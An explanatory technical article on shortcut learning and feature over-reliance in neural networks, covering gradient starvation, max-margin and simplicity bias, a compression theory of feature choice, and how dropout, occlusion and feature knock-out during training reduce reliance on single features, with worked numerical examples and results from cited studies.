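# Why neural networks over-rely on single scene features, and how feature dropout and occlusion reduce it

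## What it means to rely on one feature, and how training can hide it

Training images usually contain several features that predict the right answer, such as an object's shape, colour and texture, and the background behind it. A neural network over-relies on features when it bases its output on only one or a few of them. Its score stays high as long as those features predict the answer as they did in training, but can collapse when they change. Two related training methods aim to prevent this. Feature dropout randomly removes a whole feature, object or input stream, so the network must sometimes work without it. Occlusion training covers parts of the images while keeping the correct answer the same.

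In *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on five tasks, including placing a red block on a plate and lifting a black bag. Its policy, the network that turns camera images into arm movements, succeeded in 80.7% of trials when the scene looked as it had in training. With the same tasks and objects on a blue tabletop, it succeeded in 1 of 150 trials (0.7%), and on a brown one in 2 of 150 (1.3%). A second policy, which learned from the same demonstrations with parts of the camera images covered, succeeded in 78.0% of trials on the blue tabletop and 65.3% on the brown one, so the first policy did not fail for lack of demonstrations.

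### Why the loss leaves the choice of feature open

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers. For N examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ it is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for all the weights together, f_θ for the network and ℓ for the error on one example. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old).

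The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The step moves every weight in the direction opposite to its gradient, and η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples.

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks that give identical outputs on the training examples have identical losses, even if one relies on the object and the other on the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the task of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The network receives photographs and labels but no definition of a waterbird. Most of the waterbirds have water behind them, so relying on the background also lowers the loss.

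The robot's tabletop is a less obvious case, because a surface that looks the same in every demonstration gives no information about which movement to make. The policy probably located objects by cues that worked only on that table, such as their contrast with the surface.

### Predictive, learned and used features

A feature is any property of the input that a network can use to predict the answer, such as a colour, a texture, an object or a region. The "feature detectors" in older papers are hidden units, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. One input feature may affect many hidden units.

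How predictive a feature is depends only on the data. For a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines the predictivity of a feature z as Pr(y = sign(z)), the probability that its sign matches the label. A predictivity of 0.9 means that the feature alone gives the right answer nine times in ten. Predictivity does not measure whether the feature is relevant to the task. For example, *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions, facial expression and superficial visual properties carried comparable information about the label.

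Whether a network has learned a feature depends on what it represents internally. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) froze trained networks and fitted a linear readout to predict a chosen feature from their internal activations. Their images showed coloured, textured shapes, and in one experiment colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. The readout recovered colour almost without error from a trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, but it recovered shape considerably less well, and in some layers worse than before training. A readable feature is weak evidence of learning by itself, because colour was also perfectly readable from an untrained AlexNet. Determining what training added or removed therefore requires comparing the trained network with the untrained one.

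A network uses a feature if its output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. Ding and colleagues tested for this in simulation. They redrew the same robot and objects with different tables and walls, then measured how far the predicted movements shifted.

A network can learn a feature that has little influence on its output. To measure learning and influence separately, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) retrains only the network's last layer and checks whether the other layers represent the neglected feature well enough to answer from it. If they do, new weights in the last layer may be enough to fix the problem. Otherwise, the network has to be trained differently. According to *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a popular repair called Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the network has learned both features,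 but this assumption still lacked a theoretical justification.

Use is also a matter of degree. When two features correlate, even a statistically optimal classifier gives some weight to the less predictive one. Hermann, Mobahi and their co-authors therefore measure over-reliance as a difference:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

Reliance ranges from −1, when a network's decisions depend only on the more predictive feature, to +1, when they depend only on the less predictive one. A network with positive bias relies on the less predictive feature more than the data's statistics justify.

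### Distribution shift and three ways a feature can fail

Developers commonly test a network on a random part of the data that they held back from training. That part has the same regularities as the rest, so the test cannot distinguish a network that recognizes birds from one that relies on water. Similarly, a developer who saw only the 80.7% on the familiar table would have had no reason to expect the 0.7%. Over-reliance shows up only under distribution shift, when the data the network receives in use differs from its training data.

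*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes one common kind of shift by giving each example two labels, y for the class and b for an accompanying cue, such as the background in the bird photographs. The two are dependent in training, P(y, b) ≠ P(y)P(b), but independent at test. The share of training examples in which b disagrees with y determines how much evidence the network receives against the cue, and if that share is zero, it receives none.

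A feature that a network relies on can fail at test time in three ways. First, the feature may be missing. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, mention a camera whose pixels die over the years, and a spam filter that gives great weight to the word "hurricane", which later spam may not contain. Second, the feature may be present but have values that never occurred in training, like the blue tabletop or a scene in dim light. Third, the feature may point to the wrong answer. A landbird photographed over water has an ordinary water background, but in the training data that background meant "waterbird".

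A small calculation shows why these cases need separate tests. Suppose a classifier computes w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ and is right whenever the total is above zero. In training, f₁ = f₂ = 1 for a given example. At test time, f₂ stays at 1 but f₁ fails.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | As in training, f₁ = 1 | Missing, f₁ = 0 | Changed, f₁ = −0.2 | Wrong answer, f₁ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 3, right | 0, a guess | −0.6, wrong | −3, wrong |
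| 3, 1 | 4, right | 1, right | 0.4, right | −2, wrong |
| 1, 2 | 3, right | 2, right | 1.8, right | 1, right |

All three classifiers are correct under training conditions. The one with weights 3 and 1 also uses its second feature, so it remains correct when f₁ is missing or changes slightly. It fails when f₁ changes further, to −0.9, or contradicts the second feature outright. To be correct under contradiction, a classifier must give the reliable feature more weight than the unreliable one, and being correct with a feature removed doesn't prove that it does.

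### Shortcuts and harmless reliance

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. The paper sorts the features behind decision rules by where they fail. Uninformative features fail on the training data. Overfitting features work on the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. Shortcut features work on both but fail when the distribution shifts, while intended features keep working. Below, "shortcut" refers to a feature rather than a rule, specifically one that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the conditions of use.

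One demonstration uses small pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could separate them by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A three-layer network learned position. It classified new pictures with the same layout well, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer matched the object. In a more serious case, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to predict the disease. It did surprisingly poorly on scans from hospitals it had not seen.

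The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by three of the same researchers, stresses that position and shape were equally valid under the training set-up, so nobody had reason to expect the network to use shape. That is a fair description of the loss, but it doesn't explain why the network used position. To explain this, Hermann and colleagues (2023) add a second quantity, availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input.

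Relying on a feature is harmless as long as the feature keeps predicting the answer. Steinmann and colleagues point out that whether a feature is relevant or misleading depends on the task. If the aim were to sort the photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the misleading one. Over-reliance and shortcuts can also occur separately. For example, a robot might locate a cup with one camera and ignore a second camera that shows it just as well. It has taken no shortcut, because the first camera provides good evidence, but it will fail if that camera's lens breaks.

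Researchers disagree on how much of this to build into a definition. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended depends on the observer. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) avoids referring to intentions by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. This definition is precise, but it excludes a background that stays slightly informative in deployment, even though a network that gives such a background too much weight will still make mistakes. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) instead compares two features by the network's performance on examples where they conflict. This approach uses the third kind of failure as the test of a shortcut and does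 not cover missing features.

### One formula for four kinds of removal

Most methods that hide something during training fit one formula:

T(x) = m * x + (1 − m) * c.

Here x is the original input or an internal signal, m is the mask, c is the replacement, and * multiplies entry by entry. The formula keeps the original value where m is 1, uses the replacement where m is 0, and blends the two for values in between. Ding and colleagues apply it to camera images, but it also covers removal at other levels if x, m and c are defined to suit.

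| What disappears | What x contains | How m behaves | Common choice of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hidden units (dropout) | the outputs of one layer | independent draw for every unit | zero |
| Image regions (occlusion) | the pixels of an image | zero throughout a patch or shape | a solid colour, noise or a texture |
| Whole objects or feature maps | an object's pixels, or one detector's responses across the image | zero for everything that belongs to the object or map | background or zero |
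| Whole input streams | all values from one camera or sensor | zero for the entire stream | zero |

The grouping in the third column matters because dropping units independently rarely removes a feature that many units carry. Suppose ten hidden units each carry the same feature and training drops each unit independently with probability 0.5. All ten are dropped together with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about once in a thousand presentations, so the rest of the network almost never has to work without the feature, even though on average half of the units are absent at any moment. A mask that removes all ten at once hides the feature every time it is applied. Masks can also remove too much. If a rectangle covers the whole bird, the picture no longer determines the label.

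What replaces a feature also matters. A grey patch removes the feature, while a patch copied from another image may replace it with one that points to the wrong answer.

### Dropout and co-adaptation

Dropout is the oldest method in the table that is now routine. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes it for a layer with outputs yⱼ. For each presentation of a training example, the layer draws a new random number rⱼ for each unit, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and passes on rⱼyⱼ instead of yⱼ. A network with n units therefore contains 2ⁿ possible "thinned" networks, all sharing the same weights.

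At test time every unit is present, so the next layer would receive more input than it did in training. To correct this, the outgoing weights are multiplied by p, the probability of keeping a unit. If a unit outputs 2 and p = 0.5, the next layer receives 1 on average in training and 1 at test. Current software usually rescales during training instead. PyTorch's *Dropout* module divides the surviving outputs by the probability of survival, then makes no adjustment at test time. Its p is the probability of dropping a unit, the reverse of the convention in the 2014 paper.

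*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) presents dropout as a way to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only when several specific other units are present. Gradient descent encourages co-adaptation because it updates each weight given the current behaviour of all the other units, so a unit may change only to correct its neighbours' errors. When any neighbour may be absent, a unit can't rely on correcting those errors and has to be useful in many different contexts. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot in which fifty people must all play their parts.

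On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best earlier result for an ordinary network without extra tricks was 160 test errors. Dropping half of the hidden units and capping the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and dropping 20% of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110. In 2014 the group also inspected what individual units responded to. Most units showed no recognisable pattern without dropout, but with it they appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots. Both results concern overfitting, since the test digits came from the same source as the training digits. Reducing co-adaptation, which is the dependence of units on one another, need not reduce the output's over-reliance on a feature of the input.

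### From knock-out to occlusion

Training on inputs with a feature removed is older than dropout. Wolf and Martin (2004), in *Regularization Through Feature Knock Out*, picked two training examples at random, copied the first with its label, and overwrote one randomly chosen feature with the value from the second. In the masking formula, m is 0 for that feature and c is the second example. They reasoned that a learning algorithm cannot determine which parts of its data are reliable, so it should rely on many of them. They said they wanted redundancy and acknowledged that this conflicted with the usual preference for the simplest classifier. A conference version, *Robust Boosting for Learning from Few Examples*, followed in 2005. In 2006, Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers against the most damaging deletion of a fixed number of features instead of a random one.

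Dropout moved random removal into the hidden layers in 2012. In 2017, Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor introduced Cutout, which blanks out a rectangle of each training image. Krishna Kumar Singh and Yong Jae Lee introduced Hide-and-Seek, which hides cells of a grid, the same year. Guan-Horng Liu and colleagues also dropped entire sensor streams that year while training policies for autonomous navigation.

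## Why gradient descent settles on a few features

When several features predict the answer equally well, the loss doesn't determine which of them a network will use, but gradient descent usually does so early in training. The network comes to rely fastest on the strongest or simplest feature. Once that feature gives the right answers, the remaining error is so small that the other features get little training signal, an effect called gradient starvation. A second explanation, simplicity bias, concerns which features count as simple for a network and why training finds them first.

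### Two perfect features of unequal size

Take logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layer, and give it two inputs. The label y is +1 or −1, and both features predict it perfectly: x₁ = 4y and x₂ = y. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. The margin m is the output times the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. Because y² = 1, every example has the same margin:

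m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = 4w₁ + w₂.

The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its gradient contains the factor

r = 1/(1 + e^m),

which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. Gradient descent raises w₁ at the rate 4r and w₂ at the rate r, so w₁ is always four times w₂. The output then multiplies w₁ by an input that is also four times as large. Size therefore counts twice, and x₁ contributes 16 times as much to the margin as x₂.

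The total margin m grows at the rate 16r + r = 17r. For very small steps, the solution is m + e^m = 1 + 17t, where the training time t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Time t | Margin m | Part from x₁ | Part from x₂ | Remaining error r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 0.16 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 5.11 | 4.81 | 0.30 | 0.0060 |
| 44 | 6.61 | 6.22 | 0.39 | 0.0013 |
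| 440 | 8.92 | 8.39 | 0.52 | 0.0001 |

(With full steps at a learning rate of 1, the first step alone would take the margin to 8.5, but the ratio would still be 16 to 1.)

At t = 44, the model assigns the right answer a probability of 99.9%. Without x₁, the margin is only the 0.39 from x₂, and the probability falls to about 60%. The answer is still right, but a small disturbance could make it wrong. Reversing x₁ changes the margin to −6.22 + 0.39 = −5.83, and the model assigns the wrong answer a probability of 99.7%.

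The feature x₂ contributes little partly because it is small and partly because x₁ drives r towards zero, and neither weight can grow without r. A model trained for the same time on x₂ alone reaches a margin of 3.72, or 98% confidence, which is almost ten times what x₂ contributes when x₁ is present. Training ten times as long raises the contribution of x₂ only from 0.39 to 0.52, and reaching 3.72 would take a training time of about 10²⁶. If the two features were equal in size, they would share the margin equally even as r shrank.

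In an image, the counterpart of size is how strongly a feature affects the output when the weights change slightly. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) varied this directly in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* by adding a white patch to the corner of handwritten digits, mostly those of one class. Enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels raised their measure of how easily the network could learn from it.

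### Gradient starvation in wide networks

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended this reasoning to networks with many layers. They assumed a network so wide that each weight hardly moves during training. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights,

ŷ = Φθ,

where θ holds the changes in the weights since the start. The matrix Φ has one row per training example and one column per weight, and each entry gives the effect of that weight on the output for that example.

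They multiplied each row by its label and split the result into independent directions by singular value decomposition, YΦ = USVᵀ. Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, meaning a direction in which the weights can move together. Its strength s is the matching entry of S, and the matching column of U gives the amount of the feature in each example. The network's response to all features is

z = UᵀYŷ = SVᵀθ,

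so the response to one feature is the sum of the margins on all examples, weighted by how much of the feature each contains.

Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In other words, making feature i stronger would leave the trained network less responsive to feature j. These mathematical features need not match a colour or an object. In the worked example x₁ and x₂ always occur in the same proportion, so they form a single direction, and the theorem below does not apply to them directly.

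To find z*, Pezeshki and his co-authors added weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights, without which the weights could grow for ever. At the end of training,

z* = (1/λ) S²Uᵀα*,

where α* lists the remaining error on each example, the same quantity as r above. The formula shows how starvation comes about. A strong feature reduces the error on every example that contains it, and the response to a weaker feature depends on the errors in those same examples.

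Features do not interact if they all have the same strength, or if each occurs in only one example. Theorem 2 starts from the case of one feature per example and lets two features overlap by a small amount δ. If s₁² > s₂², then dz₂*/ds₁² < 0, so the stronger feature starves the weaker one. The derivative is −δ times a quantity that is positive when s₁ exceeds s₂ and zero when they are equal.

The proof covers wide, nearly linear networks trained with weak weight decay on two classes and two slightly coupled features. Pezeshki and colleagues also ran a numerical check with two data points and a much larger overlap. When they raised s₁ from 2 to 6 and kept s₂ at 2, the response to the second feature still fell.

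Later work found the same mechanism outside these limits. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes networks whose hidden neurons change substantially during training. Neurons that happen to start well aligned with a useful input receive larger updates and reduce the error left for the others. Weight decay then becomes the main influence on the poorly aligned neurons. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) treats networks that combine a strong text input with a weak visual one. It derives an upper bound on the training signal reaching the visual part, proportional to the error of the combined prediction. Text alone can bring that error close to zero, so an entire input stream can receive almost no training signal, as happens with x₂.

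### Spectral decoupling

The theory suggested a remedy. In the equations for α, the errors on different examples influence one another through the matrix US²Uᵀ. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the outputs:

L = Σ log(1 + e^(−yŷ)) + (λ/2)‖ŷ‖².

With this penalty, S² cancels and each example's α evolves independently. This method is called spectral decoupling. Halfway through training, a network can reduce its error on an example by relying more on a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also makes the outputs larger for all other examples that contain it, which increases the penalty.

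They tested spectral decoupling on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. A network trained on grey digits, which had no colour to rely on, reached 73.0%. The network trained with the spectral decoupling penalty had still learned colour. On blank coloured images, colour led both it and the ordinary network to the wrong answer about 90% of the time, but only the ordinary network was completely confident. With the penalty, the digit's shape could therefore override colour. The group tuned all methods on the test conditions, so these figures show what the penalty can achieve with favourable tuning, and a developer should not expect to match them.

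The second test was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Part of that gain may reflect a weak baseline. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) carefully tuned the learning rate and weight decay, and worst-group accuracy was 72.8% with ordinary training and 81.4% with spectral decoupling. On the bird photographs, it was 70.8% and 80.5%.

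The penalty cannot separate features that always vary together. In the worked example, it scales the growth rates of both weights by the same factor. It limits the total margin but leaves the ratio at 16 to 1.

### Large margins from small weights

Puli and colleagues disputed the explanation for these results. They built a task with a perfect feature, which was enough on its own to classify every example correctly, a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The shortcut was ten times as large as the perfect feature. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

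One explanation for the reliance on a few features is max-margin bias. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This favors large features, because a feature ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight. If a large shortcut feature predicts the right class for 90% of the training examples, the model can rely on it and fit the other 10% by memorizing their noise, which doesn't help on new examples. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) argues more broadly that success in training, learning the real signal and fitting noise do not necessarily progress together.

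Starvation describes how training reaches a solution and max-margin bias describes the solution itself, but both theories give the same answer for the worked example. The smallest weights that satisfy 4w₁ + w₂ = 1 are w₁ = 4/17 and w₂ = 1/17, so x₁ again supplies 16 times as much of the margin as x₂.

The theories explain spectral decoupling differently. It also works in the task built by Puli and colleagues, even though that task violates an assumption behind the starvation theory. They argue that the output penalty helps by pushing all margins towards the same value. A shortcut produces large margins where it agrees with the label and small ones where it does not, whereas the perfect feature can give every example the same margin. They proved that when there are more examples than inputs, all margins are equal only if the model uses the perfect feature alone. This also explains why the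 penalty fails in the worked example, where all margins are equal from the start.

Max-margin bias is not the whole cause either. Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained with squared error, which penalizes outputs that overshoot their target and so does not reward ever larger margins. They modelled the data as clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the trained network gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

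w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (v + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, ‖μ_k‖ the distance of its centre from zero, and v the average spread within clusters. Suppose two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the data, and both centres lie at distance 1. With v = 0.1, their weights are 0.90 and 0.33. With v = 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.98. Rare examples therefore lose influence when the data are scattered, even after training has finished.

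Under squared error, spectral decoupling left the boundary between the classes unchanged. Under cross-entropy, a strong penalty moved the boundary to the same place as under squared error, where it still favours the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues had conjectured that networks trained with squared error are more robust because they escape starvation. Even if these networks escape starvation, they can still over-rely on a common feature.

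### Simplicity bias in networks with a hidden layer

Networks favour features that need a simpler rule, not only larger ones. For example, one feature might be positive for one class and negative for the other, while a second is zero for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. Both identify the class perfectly, but the first needs only one threshold and the second needs two.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn to use only the single-threshold feature, however many more complicated features are available. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, features that are independent within each class, a wide enough gap between the classes on the simple feature, and training that converges. The trained network then behaves as if it had two hidden neurons, both responding only to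 that feature. They also proved a weaker result for wide networks in the nearly linear regime, using a much more specific dataset. In that case, the simple feature determines the predicted class but not necessarily the exact output.

They then looked for the same pattern in real images. A pretrained network converted each image into 2,048 numbers, which a small network with one hidden layer then classified. For the bird photographs, they kept the part of these numbers lying along three directions and replaced the rest with the corresponding part from another image. Accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5%. A new network trained on the discarded part alone also achieved high accuracy, so that part was still informative. This is over-reliance in the sense used here, although the three directions need not correspond to the background or any other nameable feature.

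*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) drops the requirement that a straight boundary can separate the classes. Its networks have the same two-layer architecture, with one layer of weights before the hidden neurons and one after. They start with very small weights, so the output is near zero, r is close to ½ for every example, and the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron grows at a rate that depends on how well its response matches the labels. By the time the weights reach ordinary size, the neurons that matter have clustered around a few directions, and the number of directions does not depend on the network's width.

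A hidden layer can increase the imbalance. If each weight in the worked example becomes a product of two weights, all starting at 0.01, growth compounds because each weight in a pair speeds up the other. When each weight in the x₁ pair has grown a hundredfold, to 1, each weight in the x₂ pair has grown only by a factor of the fourth root of 100, to about 0.032. The pairs' contributions to the margin are then 4 and 0.001, a ratio of 4,000 to 1 instead of 16 to 1.

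Later training can strengthen the bias. Tsoy and Konstantinov studied data whose label depends on two inputs jointly, so that no straight boundary separates the classes, and showed that the network eventually keeps only the four directions it found early. This part of the proof assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a particular way, which they supported with simulations. They also trained a deep network on images that paired a digit with a photograph, a design by Harshay Shah and colleagues in which the digit alone gives the answer. They then fitted a new readout to the network's features. With a penalty on its weights, the readout recognized the photographs about 8 percentage points less often after 256 passes through the data than after 64. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the readout needed much larger weights, because the information about the photograph was weaker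 but still present.

If the simple feature doesn't settle every answer, the network continues to learn. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, paired each digit with two kinds of photograph, so that a "1" meant either a car or a cat. The network used the digit to narrow the choice to two classes, then used the photograph to choose between them. When Du put a "1" next to photographs of dogs, the network classified 99% of them as cats. It had learned enough about animals to tell them from cars, but the digit had ruled out "dog". Retraining the last layer on new combinations raised accuracy only from 49.2% to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on photographs alone. The earlier layers apparently lacked some of the information needed to tell dogs from cats.

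### Compression and the amount of data

A 2026 theory adds a prediction about when a network will abandon a simple feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest message from which someone who has the images could recover all the labels. The message contains a rule and the corrections to its predictions. Its expected length is

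J(p) = L(p) + N·H(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe rule p, N is the number of training examples, and H(p) is the average number of bits needed to encode each label once the rule is known. With few examples, the description of the rule dominates and a simple rule wins. As N grows, mistakes become more expensive, and eventually a complicated but more accurate rule gives the shorter message.

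For a choice between the colour and the shape of a digit, the switch comes at

N = (L_shape − L_colour) / (H_colour − H_shape).

Suppose shape always gives the right answer, but describing the shape rule takes 5,000 more bits than describing the colour rule. If colour is right 75% of the time, encoding each label from colour takes 0.81 bits, and the switch to shape happens at about 6,200 examples. If colour is right 90% of the time, each label takes 0.47 bits, and the switch happens at about 10,700. If colour is always right in training, the switch never happens. More data helps only if it contains enough examples that contradict the shortcut.

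Nobody can calculate the exact length of the shortest description of a neural network, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from learning speed. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra error the networks made before learning that feature. A feature is simple by this measure if a network learns it from few examples.

Tests of the theory used small pictures of digits, which networks had to sort into two groups, below 5 and 5 or above. In one experiment, colour matched the label in 75% of training images and shape matched it in all of them. As predicted, networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

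In another experiment, more data eventually did harm. Shape could predict the label with at most 85% accuracy because some labels had been changed at random. Colour alone did not predict the label, because it indicated opposite labels in two equally common groups of images. A watermark in the last column of pixels identified the group, but a network had to memorize 100 random patterns to use it. Networks relied on shape when they had an intermediate amount of data and switched to the watermark and colour when they had more. The theory thus predicts that a network needs a minimum amount of data to stop relying on a simple shortcut, but adopts a complicated one if the amount exceeds an upper limit.

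To locate the switch, the group shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and noted which shuffle reduced accuracy more. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. Making colour less reliable caused the networks to switch to shape earlier, and adding watermark patterns caused them to switch to the watermark later. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

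This strongly supports the theory in a narrow setting. The networks had only two hidden layers, and the features were cleanly separable. The predictions also depend on measuring how quickly a network learns each feature alone. With those measurements, a developer can use the theory to predict which feature a network will rely on when more than one is available, but cannot use it to predict from the images alone which feature will be simple for the network to learn.

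### Where the explanations agree and differ

According to all these theories, a network gains little from adding a second feature once the first has removed most of the error. They differ on why the network learns a particular feature first. The starvation theory attributes this to the feature's strength, the max-margin theory to the small weights it requires, the hidden-layer proofs to the shape of the boundary, and the compression theory to the number of examples needed to learn it. These properties often favor the same feature, but not always. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut and the perfect feature both need only a single threshold, so a preference for simple boundaries cannot explain why the network relied on the shortcut.

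Starvation also begins later, when the error shrinks, whereas the neurons Tsoy and Konstantinov studied cluster while the error is still almost at its starting value. A feature can therefore fall behind before starvation begins, and starvation then keeps it from catching up.

The theories disagree less than they appear to about the effect of more data. The starvation theorem does not address how many examples a network needs before it changes features. The max-margin theorem requires enough noise inputs for the network to memorize every example that contradicts the shortcut. If the number of inputs and the share of such examples stay fixed, adding data eventually breaks that condition, and the theorem no longer guarantees reliance on the shortcut. This fits the compression theory's prediction that more contradicting examples favour the better feature.

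Ignoring weak features can help a network. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation protects against overfitting when the dominant feature works equally well in training and in use, because weaker features may include chance patterns in the training set. They found that too strong an output penalty reduced accuracy on ordinary test images. The watermark experiment is a more direct example. For a time, the bias towards simple features kept networks relying on the digit's shape instead of a complicated cue that would fail elsewhere. A method that makes a network use more features can also make it use more of those that fail outside the training set.

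## How hiding a feature in training changes what is learned

Hiding the stronger feature in some training steps counters gradient starvation because the error rises again in those steps, and only the weaker features can reduce it. The benefit depends on what later happens to the stronger feature and on whether the mask removes all of it.

### The two-feature example with x₁ hidden

Take the same classifier as before, with inputs x₁ = 4y and x₂ = y, and set x₁ to zero in a random half of the training steps. Let c₁ = 4w₁ and c₂ = w₂ be the contributions of the two features to the margin. The margin is c₁ + c₂ when x₁ is visible and c₂ when it is hidden, so the average loss is

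L = ½ log(1 + e^(−(c₁ + c₂))) + ½ log(1 + e^(−c₂)).

The remaining error at margin m is again r(m) = 1/(1 + e^m). For very small steps, the contributions grow at the rates

dc₁/dt = 8 r(c₁ + c₂),

dc₂/dt = ½ r(c₁ + c₂) + ½ r(c₂).

Unlike r(c₁ + c₂), the new term ½ r(c₂) does not contain c₁ and shrinks only when x₂ can give the right answer by itself. Solving the two equations numerically gives these values:

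| Time t | c₁ | c₂ | c₂ without hiding | Probability of the right answer, x₁ missing | Probability of the right answer, x₁ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 58% | 19% |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 83% | 14% |
| 44 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 95% | 27% |
| 440 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 99.5% | 70% |

When x₁ is hidden half the time, x₂ contributes about 3 at t = 44, compared with 0.39 after ordinary training. Without x₁, the model is then 95% confident in the right answer instead of 60%. In a model trained on x₂ alone for the same time, x₂ contributes 3.72, so hiding x₁ half the time recovers most of the contribution lost to starvation.

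Hiding a feature during training protects the model well when that feature is missing, but only partly when it is misleading. If x₁ is reversed, the margin is about 3 − 4 = −1, so the model is still wrong, though the margin is much better than the −5.83 after ordinary training. The hidden steps train the model to work without x₁, but x₁ is always correct when it is visible, so c₁ keeps growing too.

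In this example, c₂ overtakes c₁ at about t = 157, but only because x₂ always predicts the label correctly. If x₂ were correct 90% of the time, the hidden steps would stop raising c₂ at log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The contribution of x₁ would pass that value early and keep growing, so a reversed x₁ would outweigh x₂ however long training lasted.

The replacement value can change this result. Suppose training replaces x₁ with its value from another random example, as in the knock-out method of Wolf and Martin, instead of setting it to zero. If the classes are equally common, half of the replacements indicate the wrong class, so x₁ contradicts the label in a quarter of all steps. At t = 44, c₁ is then about 0.6 and c₂ about 3.6. With x₁ reversed, the margin is about +3. But the model now makes little use of x₁, which would be a drawback if x₁ were the reliable feature and x₂ the one that failed.

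### Averaging over random deletions

The example is a special case of a method that van der Maaten, Chen and two co-authors call marginalized corrupted features. van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, minimize the expected loss over all possible corruptions of each training example:

L(w) = (1/N) Σₙ E[ℓ(x̃ₙ, yₙ; w)],

where x̃ₙ is a randomly corrupted copy of xₙ. Training on many corrupted copies approximates this average. For linear classifiers with squared or exponential loss, the average can be calculated exactly for many kinds of noise, including random deletion, provided that the noise affects each feature independently.

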